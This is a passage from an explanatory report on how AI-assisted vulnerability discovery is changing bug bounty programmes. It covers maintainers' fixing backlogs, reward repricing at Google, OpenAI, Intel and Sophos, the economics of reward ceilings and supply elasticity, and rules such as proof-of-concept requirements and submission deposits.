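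Checking proven researchers' reports first can confirm more real flaws in the same amount of checking time. Suppose staff can check 16 reports a day and 20 arrive. Proven researchers send five, of which three are real, and everyone else sends 15, of which 5 percent are real. Checking in order of arrival confirms about 3 real flaws a day, while checking the proven researchers' reports first confirms about 3.55.

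The four reports left over each day would then all come from newcomers. After 20 working days, 80 of their reports would be waiting, including about four real flaws. A newcomer would wait more than seven working days for a check, compared with five if everyone waited equally, while a proven researcher would get one the same day. At Google, most people who found real flaws were incidental researchers rather than professionals, so a rule like Bugcrowd's could delay many of the people an open programme is meant to attract.

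## Fixing what is found

A false report needs no more work once it has been rejected, but a true one needs somebody to write a fix, test it, release a new version and warn the people who use the code. No filter can remove that work, and faster triage only makes it arrive sooner. Pesoli and colleagues expect the scarce effort to shift to reviewing and releasing fixes, and they note that maintainers' capacity doesn't grow automatically when AI finds more flaws.

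### What one flaw asks of a small project

Suppose three volunteers run an open-source project and each gives it three hours a week, about what some of curl's volunteers can spare. Rejecting a false report takes them an hour. Confirming a real flaw also takes an hour, and then the other work begins:

- two hours to write the fix
- two hours to test it on the systems the software supports
- two hours to add it to older versions still in use and release them
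- two hours to write a public notice with a severity rating and a CVE number, the identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

The volunteers can therefore either reject nine false reports or deal with one real flaw each week. If the project receives reports of four real flaws a week, its backlog grows by three a week, or more than 150 a year, even if it receives no false reports.

These hours are invented, but open-source projects do have a backlog of unpatched flaws. In a press release from the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, the head of the security company Endor Labs claims that maintainers have patched fewer than 5 percent of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it may benefit from a low figure, but in April Anthropic gave an even lower one, under 1 percent,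 for the potential flaws its own model had found. Many of these flaws were only weeks old when the companies counted, so the share that maintainers eventually fix should be higher.

### Faster fixes and a longer backlog

Companies with paid developers are also falling behind. HackerOne reports that from 2024 to 2026, the number of valid reports still open rose 131 percent, and the number of open critical reports rose 123 percent. The backlog grew even though the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62, and the average for critical flaws fell 61 percent.

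More reports alone can't explain why the backlog grew to 2.31 times its old size. In a steady queue, the number of open reports equals the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each one stays open. If that average really fell from 135 days to 62, five times as many valid reports would have to be arriving to produce this backlog, but HackerOne's count of valid reports rose just 9 percent in the latest year.

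The likely explanation is that an average resolution time includes only the reports that somebody has resolved. A flaw that has been open for two years doesn't affect the average until its owner fixes it. The table shows a hypothetical company that fixes 90 flaws a year, taking 20 days over each new flaw and reaching each old one after 280 days:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports received | 100 | 110 |
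| New flaws fixed | 50 | 75 |
| Old flaws fixed | 40 | 15 |
| Average time to fix | 136 days | 63 days |
| Growth of the backlog | 10 | 20 |

This company's average time to fix a flaw halves in the second year because the staff fix more new flaws and fewer old ones, not because they work faster. The backlog also grows twice as fast. If the company cleared its oldest reports, its average would rise.

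HackerOne's customers may also have become faster. The ages of the reports still open would help show how much of the improvement is real. The 131 percent seems to be a total for the whole platform, so new customers would increase it too.

In a HackerOne survey of 111 security leaders, 70 percent said validated findings enter their backlog faster than their teams can fix them. The survey was not limited to HackerOne's customers, but it measured opinions rather than counting reports. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the backlog, which it calls "Exposure Debt", because it sells products for validating and fixing flaws and advertises them next to its figures.

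### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund for flaws in open-source software, was an attempt to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them. According to a presentation about the fund, finders under earlier arrangements often delayed telling maintainers about a flaw while they contacted individual companies. The fund paid only after a fix, which was meant to prevent this delay.

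Each sponsoring company decides privately how much it will pay for a flaw of each severity, and the public reward is the sum of these amounts, as HackerOne's *Internet Bug Bounty* explains. If 20 companies each offer $250 for a high-severity flaw, the reward is $5,000. The researcher gets $4,000 of this and the project gets $1,000.

Sponsors choose a price per flaw, not a total. If AI tools raise the number of qualifying flaws from 10 a month to 50, each company's monthly bill rises from $2,500 to $12,500. A sponsor that finds this too expensive can reduce its contribution or leave at any time.

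The projects' 20 percent never paid for much work. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts total awards at more than $1.5 million. If the split had applied from the start, the projects' share would be about $300,000, or $23,000 a year across all projects, enough to pay for 230 hours of work a year at $100 an hour.

HackerOne paused new submissions in March because, it said, the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". But the pause also ended payments for fixing bugs, which was the work in short supply. The pause may discourage some people from searching for bugs, though curl's experience suggests that many valid reports arrive without a bounty. HackerOne still offers qualifying projects free use of its platform, including AI-assisted triage, but this mainly helps them sort reports.

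HackerOne promised that submissions already in progress would continue to payment "without disruption". It was later reported to have cut the payouts for these submissions. Its policy history lists no reward amounts, so it neither confirms nor rules this out. The rewards could also have fallen without a policy change if sponsors had left.

Node.js had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 but had to pause them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no independent budget for a bounty. The project still accepts and triages reports through HackerOne and promises the same response times. Its team therefore has the same work without its 20 percent share, after a winter in which it received more reports than it could handle. The project will reconsider if it gets dedicated funding.

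### Chrome's fixing agents

Google, which has the money to automate much of this work, describes how AI agents now help to fix flaws in Chrome. One agent takes a confirmed flaw and writes several candidate fixes. A second, called the critic, picks the best one, and the two agents then revise it in a loop that imitates a code review. Other agents write tests and check that they work on all platforms Chrome supports, which Google says can save weeks of developer time. A developer then reviews the result.

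AI models now write candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

Part of the increase comes from finding more flaws, since Google also scans the code with AI. One flaw it found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Google doesn't say how many flaws are still waiting to be fixed or how many fixes caused new problems, so the 1,072 measures how much work the team finished but not whether it is keeping up.

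Google is also trying to make whole classes of flaw harmless, the only approach that doesn't take more work as the number of reports rises. For example, it is deploying a protection intended to neutralise up to 90 percent of one common type of memory error in the part of Chrome that handles graphics. AI tools also check new code before it is added to the browser, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

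A small project could copy some of this, since the models are commercially available. It would still need automated tests that cover every supported system and developers with time to review the results. Mozilla, which is much larger than most open-source projects, needed more than 100 people for its own wave of Firefox fixes.

Chrome and its related projects use more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users. If the maintainers of those components fall behind, Chrome's users are at risk too, so Google has a practical reason to help pay for fixes elsewhere.

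### Paying for patches

Bounty programmes can pay outsiders to fix flaws as well as find them. When Google froze its open-source bounty programme in October, it suggested that researchers try its Patch Rewards Program instead, as Poireault reports. Under its revised bounty rules, Google also pays extra for reports that include a proposed patch, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

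A patch from a stranger saves a maintainer time only if

g × w > r

where g is the chance that the patch is good, w is the time the maintainer would need to write one, and r is the time it takes to review the stranger's patch. In the study of DARPA's contest, experts rejected 38 to 46 percent of the AI-written patches that had passed every automatic check, so g was a little under 0.6. If a fix takes four hours to write and one hour to review, the patch saves about 1.3 hours on average. If the review takes two and a half hours, the patch costs more time than it saves.

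AI agents are much better at patching a flaw somebody has described than at finding one, so a reward for patches could attract the same flood of submissions as a reward for reports. A programme can limit this by paying only for merged patches, but somebody still has to read the ones that are not merged.

There is little evidence on how well patch rewards work. Google started a related scheme that pays people to extend OSV-SCALIBR, its tool for finding vulnerabilities in the components a program uses. Google says the contributions have helped it find and deal with a number of leaked secrets, but the scheme does not pay people to fix flaws in other software.

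### Paying for maintainers' time

Another option is to fund the maintainers directly. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security*. Alpha-Omega, a fund for securing open-source projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage the money, and both are part of the Linux Foundation. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the aim as going beyond finding vulnerabilities to deploying fixes.

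If the whole sum bought maintainers' time at $100 an hour, it would pay for 125,000 hours, or about 70 people for a year. At nine hours per flaw, as in the volunteer project above, they could deal with nearly 14,000 flaws. But the grants also have to pay for security tools, and the work will continue after the money runs out. For comparison, HackerOne's customers paid researchers $89.1 million in one year, though mostly for flaws in their own products.

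Some of the donors also sell the models that people use to find the flaws. Accounts of Alpha-Omega's results so far come mainly from its funders. In the Linux Foundation announcement, a director at AWS credits it with enabling critical fixes in Node.js and PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, but gives no numbers. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026) quotes the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He was more hopeful that OpenSSF could help overworked maintainers process reports.

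### Clearinghouses

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to provide some of that practical help. It collects reports of flaws in important open-source software, removes duplicates, helps to prepare fixes and coordinates with the maintainers before anyone publishes the flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee. The more than 20 founding members would therefore supply at least 20 engineers and perhaps 200.

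The engineers probably matter more than removing duplicates. Two months after the launch, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technology chief estimated that 30 percent were duplicates. If the other 700 of every 1,000 reports are real, and each report takes an hour to check and eight hours to fix, removing the duplicates saves 300 hours of checking and leaves 5,600 hours of fixing.

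In August Akrites was still testing its platform, which was due to start taking automated reports in September. The testing included a security audit, which was sensible because the platform will hold details of thousands of unfixed flaws. Akrites has shown that it can attract reports and members, but there are no published figures yet on how many fixes have reached users.

Some open-source developers distrust Akrites. *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, who accused the companies behind the Linux Foundation of putting users at risk. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would publish its own fixed versions when a project didn't act fast enough. Wheeler (2026), replying on the same mailing list, pointed out that the announcement allows this only for packages with no active maintainer. Wheeler works at the Linux Foundation but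 not on Akrites.

Athena, a similar coalition led by the security company Chainguard, has reported more output. By June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Most users benefit from a patch only once the maintainers accept it, and the number accepted is not public. Athena also plans to build hardened versions of affected projects before it discloses the flaws, so people who use those versions could be protected earlier than everyone else.

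### Disclosure deadlines

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the owner time to fix it before they publish the details. Many set a deadline, often 90 days, so the owner can't ignore the report forever. The deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which helped found Akrites, says AI has "outpaced" this model of coordinated disclosure.

A deadline for each flaw works badly when many flaws are reported at once. The three volunteers above can fix about 13 flaws in 90 days. If they receive 40 on the same day, the details of 27 will become public before those flaws are fixed. Larger projects face the same problem. At four hours per patch, reviewing OpenAI's 948 Linux patches within 90 days would take more than seven people working full time.

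Longer deadlines would help the volunteers, but they also give other people more time to find the same flaw. Wheeler quotes a warning on the Akrites website that five people can report the same flaw in a popular library in one week. Attackers can use similar models, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to. For Chrome, 90 days is far longer than necessary, since Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days.

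A single deadline is therefore a poor fit for both kinds of project. Someone who finds many flaws would do better to send the most serious first, include a tested patch with each, and send more only as the project catches up. Minor flaws can often wait. Nothing urgent came up when curl stopped accepting security reports for all of July, although one month at one project is weak evidence.

In open-source software, a fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone can read the code change and work out what was wrong. Changes to Chrome's main code normally take weeks to reach most users, so Google copies serious security fixes straight into the current release and is testing two security updates a week. A small project that saves its fixes for a monthly release does less work per flaw, but attackers may have up to a month to study each fix before users can install it.

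## How rewards are being repriced

An owner that can't keep up with the flaws it already knows about still has to decide what to pay for the next one. A reward buys knowledge of one flaw. The owner shouldn't pay more for that knowledge than the harm it avoids, after allowing for the cost of the fix, or more than it would spend finding the flaw itself. Checking reports, including the invalid ones, uses up part of the money. The most an owner should pay is therefore

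reward ceiling = min(H, S) − K

where H is the harm avoided, S is the owner's own cost of finding the flaw, K is the checking cost per valid report, and min(H, S) is the lower of H and S.

In an invented example, a flaw would do $50,000 of harm, the owner could find it for $900, and each report costs $100 to check. If one report in four is valid, checking costs $400 per valid report, so the ceiling on the reward is $900 − $400 = $500. If only one in ten is valid, checking costs $1,000 per valid report and the ceiling falls below zero, so the owner would save money by closing the programme and doing its own search. Invalid reports can therefore lower the reward for valid ones, even though the valid ones are as useful as before.

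If a better model cuts the owner's search cost from $900 to $600, the ceiling drops from $500 to $200. But if the owner's search can't find the flaw at any reasonable cost, the ceiling depends on the harm and stays at $49,600. Cheaper AI search should therefore lower rewards for flaws that owners can find themselves and leave other rewards unchanged.

Researchers have a minimum price too. A researcher who also spends $900 per flaw and reports first 60 percent of the time needs $1,500 to break even, three times what this owner should offer. A $500 reward would be enough only if the researcher found the flaw for $300 or less, or by accident. Pesoli and colleagues list the availability of substitutes among the things that determine what a buyer will pay, and an owner's AI search is a substitute for outside reports.

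### What higher rewards bought in 2024

Owners also need to know how many more flaws a higher reward would bring in. Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, the percentage change in reports for each one percent change in reward. The best estimates come from Wang and colleagues' study of a reward increase at Google shortly before AI tools became common among researchers.

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for flaws in Tier 0, the systems where a flaw would have global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in Tier 3 stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it, using the 957 flaws in Google's records. They excluded flaws from special grants and live events, and calculated elasticities from the average rewards Google paid, not the advertised maximums.

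| Flaws | Rise in flaws per month | Rise in average reward | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 55% | 230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptionally good reports ("high merit") | 211% | 157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | About 900% | About 124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The Tier 0 percentages are estimates from other figures in the paper, which imply about six such flaws in the 18 months before the rise and 20 in the six months after. With so few flaws, the interval is very wide, but even at its lower end, the number of Tier 0 flaws grew more than twice as fast as the reward. The interval for high-merit reports includes 1, so their number may have grown faster or slower than the reward.

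The evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of flaws is weak. Google received about 13 more a month after it raised rewards in July 2024, but the number might have been rising anyway. To test this, Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the change and measured the gap between them at that point. The gap was ten more flaws a month, with an interval from eight fewer to 28 more, so it could easily be chance. When they removed flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40 percent of the main programme's total, the overall increase disappeared.

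The result for Tier 0 is stronger. The gap at July 2024 was 2.3 flaws a month, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the increase remained without the cloud flaws. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards didn't change, showed no significant rise in any type of flaw.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. Established researchers found more Tier 0 flaws. A small group of very productive newcomers joined them, none of whom had moved from other Google programmes. This fits the paper's distinction between professional and incidental researchers.

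In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data and found a low elasticity, meaning that higher rewards brought in few extra valid reports. This mostly agrees with the Google study, despite the 7.24 found there, because Sridhar and Ng estimated one response for valid reports of every kind, and Google's figure for all flaws is also low, at 0.21. The methods differ too. Sridhar and Ng compared companies, and a company that pays more may differ in other ways, such as having software that is harder to break. Wang and colleagues compared the same programme before and after its rewards changed.

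The elasticity largely determines what each extra flaw costs, because an owner that raises a reward also pays more for the flaws it would have received anyway. Suppose an owner buys 100 flaws at $1,000 each and raises the reward by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.2, it receives 102 flaws and spends $112,200, so the two extra flaws cost $6,100 each. With an elasticity of 7.24, it receives about 172 flaws, and each extra flaw costs about $1,240. An owner with a limited budget should therefore raise the top rewards first.

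Google's average figures imply that its monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase comes to about $11,500 for each of the 13 extra flaws a month, though the new mix of flaws was also more valuable. This figure is a better comparison with the ceiling than the $4,175 average reward.

The study is a limited guide to 2026. Only Google raised its rewards at the time, so some of the new talent may have come from other companies' programmes. If every owner raised rewards together, each would gain less. The study also counted confirmed flaws, not the reports that Google's staff had to read to find them. The steady number of newcomers suggests that the higher rewards didn't attract many beginners in 2024, but sending a report took much more work then. People's time also limited the growth of supply. Someone with an AI agent can now respond to a higher reward by paying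 for more runs, so elasticities may be higher, for false reports as well as real ones.

### Google's cuts and increases in 2026

In spring 2026 Google raised its rewards for Android and lowered those for Chrome. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported the changes on 5 May and linked them to a surge of submissions, many of which were poor or described flaws that attackers couldn't use in practice.

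Google now pays a basic reward of $500 for a memory flaw in Chrome, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It multiplies this by factors for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how far they can exploit it. Researchers pointed out that some rewards are a tenth of what they were. Google is also phasing out the bonuses it introduced the year before for showing that a flaw lets an attacker run code or read and write memory at will.

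Google did not change Chrome's maximum reward. In 2024 it had raised the maximum to $250,000 for running code outside the browser's sandbox, as TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000* reported. A complete chain of exploits against the browser still earns up to that amount, 500 times the new basic reward. Google also offers a $250,000 bonus for defeating MiraclePtr, one of Chrome's main defences against memory errors.

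For Android and Google's own devices, the largest rewards went up by half:

| Achievement | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a Pixel phone's Titan M security chip without any action by the user, and staying there | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same, without staying there | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Stealing data from the phone's secure hardware | $250,000 | $375,000 |

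Google also narrowed what it pays for. Reports of flaws in the Linux kernel, which Android uses, now qualify mainly if the flaws are in parts that Google maintains. For flaws elsewhere in the kernel, the researcher must prove that an attacker could use them on Android or one of Google's devices.

Google gave two main reasons. For Android, it wants researchers to concentrate on flaws that affect users most and are harder for AI tools to find. For Chrome, it said that AI has made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools can now explain bugs and suggest fixes. It therefore wants short reports with a file that triggers the bug and whatever its staff need to validate and route it. Google no longer needs to pay for the explanation, which was part of what its rewards bought. A report that a machine can test also costs less to check, which raises the ceiling a little.

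The 2024 elasticities suggest why Google could afford such a large cut. Suppose Chrome had been paying $5,000 each for reports of 100 routine flaws and cut the reward to $500. With an elasticity of 0.21, it would lose between 19 and 38 of those reports, depending on how the estimate is applied to so large a change. Spending would fall from $500,000 to between $31,000 and $41,000, a saving of at least $12,000 per lost report. The cut makes sense if Google's own search can find the unreported flaws for less than that. But the estimate comes from a reward increase in a different programme, and a cut might drive away more people than it implies.

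Google still expected its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If the reward for a typical Chrome flaw falls and the total rises, Google must be expecting many more flaws, more of the largest awards, or both.

### OpenAI, Intel and Sophos

In November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for the most exceptional critical flaws remains $100,000, which OpenAI had earlier raised from $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

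Bonuses can raise that by up to $72,000. One rewards high-quality reports, and OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers write a fix. Another increases through five loyalty levels, which gives researchers a reason to keep working on OpenAI's products. Short campaigns will offer separate bonuses for testing newly launched features. Ticong (2026) adds in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company is planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

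OpenAI applied the new reward ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and it will make up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. Otherwise, researchers who expect a rise would gain by holding reports back, leaving flaws open for longer. Chrome's programme says it pays only the rewards listed in its rules when it received the report.

Some owners have stopped paying altogether. Intel used to pay from $500 for a minor flaw in its least important products to $100,000 for a critical flaw in its most important ones, according to its reward table on the platform Intigriti. Downing (2026), in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, reported in September that the rewards appeared to be suspended and that a new disclosure programme pays nothing. Garland groups Intel with organisations that stopped paying because of AI reports, but this is a guess,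 since Intel gave no reason.

Google suspended its open-source programme in October, after months of praising AI for making bug hunting faster (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The programme was one of the two with unchanged rewards that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Its rewards had stayed level for years, then dropped to zero for flaws in Google's open-source products.

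The security company Sophos kept its 2025 maximum reward at $80,000. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the largest reward it paid that year was $8,000. It paid $59,400 in total for a little over 52 reports, an average of at most about $1,140 per report.

### Are prices splitting?

Many people in the market expect prices to split, with rewards falling for routine flaws that AI finds easily and rising for hard ones. Owners have changed their rewards in several different ways:

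| Programme | Ordinary flaws | Hardest flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Basic reward for memory flaws cut to $500 | Unchanged, up to $250,000 |
| Android and Google devices | Stricter rules for kernel flaws | Up by half, to as much as $1.5 million |
| OpenAI | Midpoints for medium flaws and above more than quadrupled on average | Basic maximum unchanged at $100,000, bonuses added |
| Google open source | Suspended | Suspended |
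| Intel | Apparently suspended | Apparently suspended |
| Sophos | No change reported for 2025 | Unchanged, up to $80,000 |

Only Google has clearly widened the gap between rewards for routine and hard flaws, and even there, Chrome did so by cutting its lowest rewards without raising its highest. OpenAI did almost the opposite, raising its medium rewards and leaving its highest basic reward unchanged. The program owners that stopped paying ended rewards for both routine and hard flaws.

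Market-wide figures don't show a split either. HackerOne's customers paid about $966 per valid report in the year to June 2026, compared with $954 a year earlier. This doesn't rule out a split, since rewards could have fallen for cheap flaws and risen for valuable ones without changing the average much. But the share of valid reports that HackerOne rated high or critical was growing by spring 2026, which should have raised the average. Rewards for flaws of the same severity may therefore have fallen slightly.

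Advertised maximums are also poor evidence of what owners pay, because raising one costs an owner nothing until somebody earns it. Google's $1.5 million limit mostly indicates what it would like researchers to look for, and the same is true of the $2 million that, according to Garland, Apple offers for exploits as powerful as those in commercial spyware. The cut to $500 affects many more reports than either maximum.

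Access to the code may explain the differences better than difficulty does. Chrome, Google's open-source projects, curl and Nextcloud all publish code that anyone can scan, and all of them have cut, suspended or ended rewards. OpenAI runs its main products on its own servers, so outsiders have to test them without seeing most of the code. It is therefore less likely to receive duplicate reports, and its own scans are less likely to find what a persistent outsider finds by using the product. But Firefox is open source and Mozilla was still paying in spring 2026, while Intel doesn't publish most of its designs and apparently stopped paying. These programmes are too few to settle the question.

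The boundary between routine and hard work is also moving. In 2025 Google offered a bonus for proof that a Chrome flaw let an attacker run code, but a year later it was withdrawing the bonus after a surge of AI-driven submissions. Xint's tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine showed a similarly fast change. An owner that pays for what AI can't yet do will have to revise its reward table often.

### Owners searching their own code

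Google's cut to Chrome rewards makes more sense in light of its own search for flaws. In early 2026 the Chrome team built agents that used Google's Gemini models to search the browser's code for flaws. Google then gave them a record of every published Chrome flaw and the code's full change history. It added a second agent that reviews the findings, and runs the search repeatedly because one run can miss what another finds and newer models find more. Google can also switch between its own models and freely available ones to use the strengths of each.

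Once an owner scans its code regularly, an outside report saves it very little searching. The S in the ceiling formula applies only when a report replaces some search, and a regular scan runs whether or not anyone sends a report. If the scan would have found the flaw anyway, the report is worth only the harm it avoids by arriving earlier. Suppose the next scan would find a flaw in 30 days, and there is a 1 percent chance that attackers use it before then and do $50,000 of harm. The report avoids $500 of expected harm. After $400 of checking, the owner should pay no more than $100, even if searching for the flaw from scratch would have cost $900.

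This is why the Chrome team says it wants reports that are "additive to what we are finding internally". Reporting a flaw the agents would never find can still be worth as much as the harm the flaw would do. But neither side knows in advance which flaws those are, because the researcher can't see Google's list of findings and Google can't always tell what its next scan would have found.

Chrome's older rules put that risk on the researcher. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a flaw counts as already known if Google's internal fuzzers find it within 48 hours of the report, and the researcher earns nothing. Flaws in code less than a week old usually don't qualify either. The FAQ dates from before the 2026 changes and mentions only fuzzers. A similar rule for AI agents would leave many more reports unpaid. In the earlier example, the researcher who expected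 to earn $100 per report would lose the whole profit if the owner's tools found a third of the researcher's new flaws first.

Smaller owners can buy similar tools from companies such as XBOW and Xint, and scanning itself can be very cheap.

The cost of finding a flaw includes checking the scanner's warnings as well as running the scan. Contrast Security's estimate has $315 for scanning and $128,000 for checking. If that scan revealed 100 real flaws, the owner would be spending about $1,280 on each. An owner that counted only the $315 would put the figure at about $3 and cut its rewards far too much. A tool that tests its own findings, as Google's and Mozilla's systems do, brings the cost of scanning closer to the full cost of finding a flaw, so owners with such tools have more reason to lower rewards than owners with a scanner and a long list of warnings.

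Mozilla's results show that a software owner can take over much of the work of finding security bugs. Outsiders reported only about a tenth of the security bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026. Without its own search, Mozilla might later have paid outsiders for reports of some of the others, and it might have learned of some from victims of attacks.

OpenAI's engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes, in what it calls the Defense Factory. OpenAI still raised its rewards, so internal search doesn't always push them down. One possible reason for the increase is that its search is better at finding flaws in code than at finding ways to misuse a live service. Another is that a break-in at OpenAI would do so much harm that it wants as many people looking as possible. The company described the increase as encouragement for independent researchers,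 which fits both explanations.

### The case for still paying outsiders

The chief executive of HackerOne argues that hunters who all use the same few AI models share the same blind spots, and that people still contribute expertise the models lack (Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). HackerOne's income depends on owners believing this, but some independent evidence supports it. In the test by Yang and colleagues, all six agents failed on the same 69 of the 132 business-logic flaws, although someone had already found every one of them. The agents had little time and money, but larger budgets helped very little.

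Different models also miss different bugs, so an owner can narrow shared blind spots without paying outsiders by running several models, as the Chrome team does. Running more models can't supply what a person learns from using a product for years or from attacking it for a different purpose.

Sophos describes a case from 2020 in which researchers at Code White, a German security company, were trying to build an exploit for their own authorised attack exercises. They failed, but in the process found a flaw that could have let attackers run code on Sophos firewalls. They reported it through the bounty programme late one evening. Sophos reproduced it about thirteen and a half hours later and released a first fix that day.

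Sophos also says it will never catch everything itself, because it can't reproduce every configuration its customers use. It adds that outsiders test all year round and that its engineers learn from talking to them.

Sophos has published enough data to estimate what its bug bounty programme costs per flaw. Since December 2017 it has received 7,091 submissions and paid $599,695 for 1,343 vulnerabilities, about $447 each. If each submission cost $100 to check, checking would have cost $709,100, or $528 per paid flaw, which is more than the rewards. To be cheaper than the programme, Sophos's own search would have to find flaws for less than the combined cost of about $975 each. AI might already do so for routine flaws, but $975 would be a low price for the most serious flaws found through the programme.

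AI-assisted researchers are also finding more of the flaws that owners' scans tend to miss. Bugcrowd's Michael Skelton told Sophos about a notable rise in authorisation flaws, which let people do things they have no right to do. In many programmes, a person finds one way around the controls and then uses AI to look for the same weakness across the rest of the company's websites. Flaws that used to emerge over years can now surface in hours or days. This is a reason to pay outsiders who bring the initial idea. But an owner may also receive dozens of variations on one mistake within a week, and will need to decide whether to pay for each of them or only once.

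Sophos thinks software owners should both run bounty programmes that reward realistic exploitability, combinations of flaws and new kinds of attack, and use AI to search their own code. It says makers of closed-source software have an advantage over outsiders if they search their code first, because they have the source, the build system and the tests.

The most important open question about the value of bounties is whether outsiders find flaws that the owner would have missed. Wang and colleagues found that higher rewards at Google attracted more reports of high-value flaws, but they couldn't determine how many of those flaws Google's engineers would have found anyway.

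An owner can roughly estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing its own findings with outsiders' reports. Suppose the owner finds 80 flaws, outsiders report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The owner found half of the flaws that outsiders reported, so it has probably found about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 160, including about 70 that neither has found. If all 20 outside reports had already been on the owner's list, the owner could reasonably cut its rewards.

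This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If outsiders run the same models as the owner, both will mostly find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the owner will wrongly conclude that few remain. Reports from people who work differently are therefore worth more to the owner than a count of them would show.

For the most serious flaws, paying nothing also increases the risk that researchers will sell to exploit brokers, which the ceiling formula only partly captures. Google acknowledges in Chrome's FAQ that brokers may pay more than it does, but argues that researchers who report to Google get public credit and know that nobody will use their work against activists or dissidents. Those reasons may persuade a researcher to accept $250,000 instead of a larger offer, but they will persuade fewer people to accept nothing.

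## Rules that limit who may submit

Cutting rewards discourages good reports as well as bad ones, and curl kept receiving reports after it stopped paying for them. Owners and platforms have therefore added rules that a sender must satisfy before anyone considers a report. These rules require effort, money or personal details from the sender.

Sending an unchecked report is profitable on average when the reward times the chance of earning it exceeds the cost of sending it. Most of the rules raise that cost or penalize wrong reports, and some limit how many unchecked reports one person can send. The rules differ greatly in how much they burden a careful researcher.

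### Proof of concept

In May 2026 GitHub announced that it would treat a report as incomplete unless it included a working proof of concept that demonstrated real harm. Saying that a flaw "could lead to" an attack is no longer enough. GitHub allows AI tools but expects the sender to have reproduced what the tool found. Reports that lead only to a small fix in the code or documentation now earn GitHub merchandise instead of money.

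Requiring a working proof with each report raises the chance of success a sender needs to break even. With a $500 reward, a sender who spends $5 on a report needs a 1 percent chance, but one who must also spend $100 worth of time on a proof needs a 21 percent chance. The rule has a stronger effect on reports of flaws that don't exist, because nobody can build a working proof of them. It adds little work for a researcher who has tested a real flaw, since they usually have the proof already. An AI agent can still write a program that looks like a proof but demonstrates nothing, and the owner has to run it to find out.

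Apple has made proofs easier to check with Target Flags, which its guidelines describe as values in its operating systems that a researcher can capture only by getting past a particular defence. Apple can tell from a captured flag how far the attack went, and it pays for such reports before the fix is ready.

Some programmes ask less of researchers they already know. Code4rena, a platform where researchers examine blockchain software, requires a runnable proof for serious flaws in many of its auditing contests, but its *Submission guidelines* exempt researchers with a good enough record. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) puts more weight on confirmed flaws but keeps changes to the reporting process small so that successful researchers can carry on as before.

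### Deposits and fees

In a May 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl would charge the senders of slop for the wasted time if it could. Some blockchain programmes do charge for invalid reports. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, for each report. The sender loses the deposit if the report is invalid and gets it back if the report is valid or describes something the owner decides not to fix.

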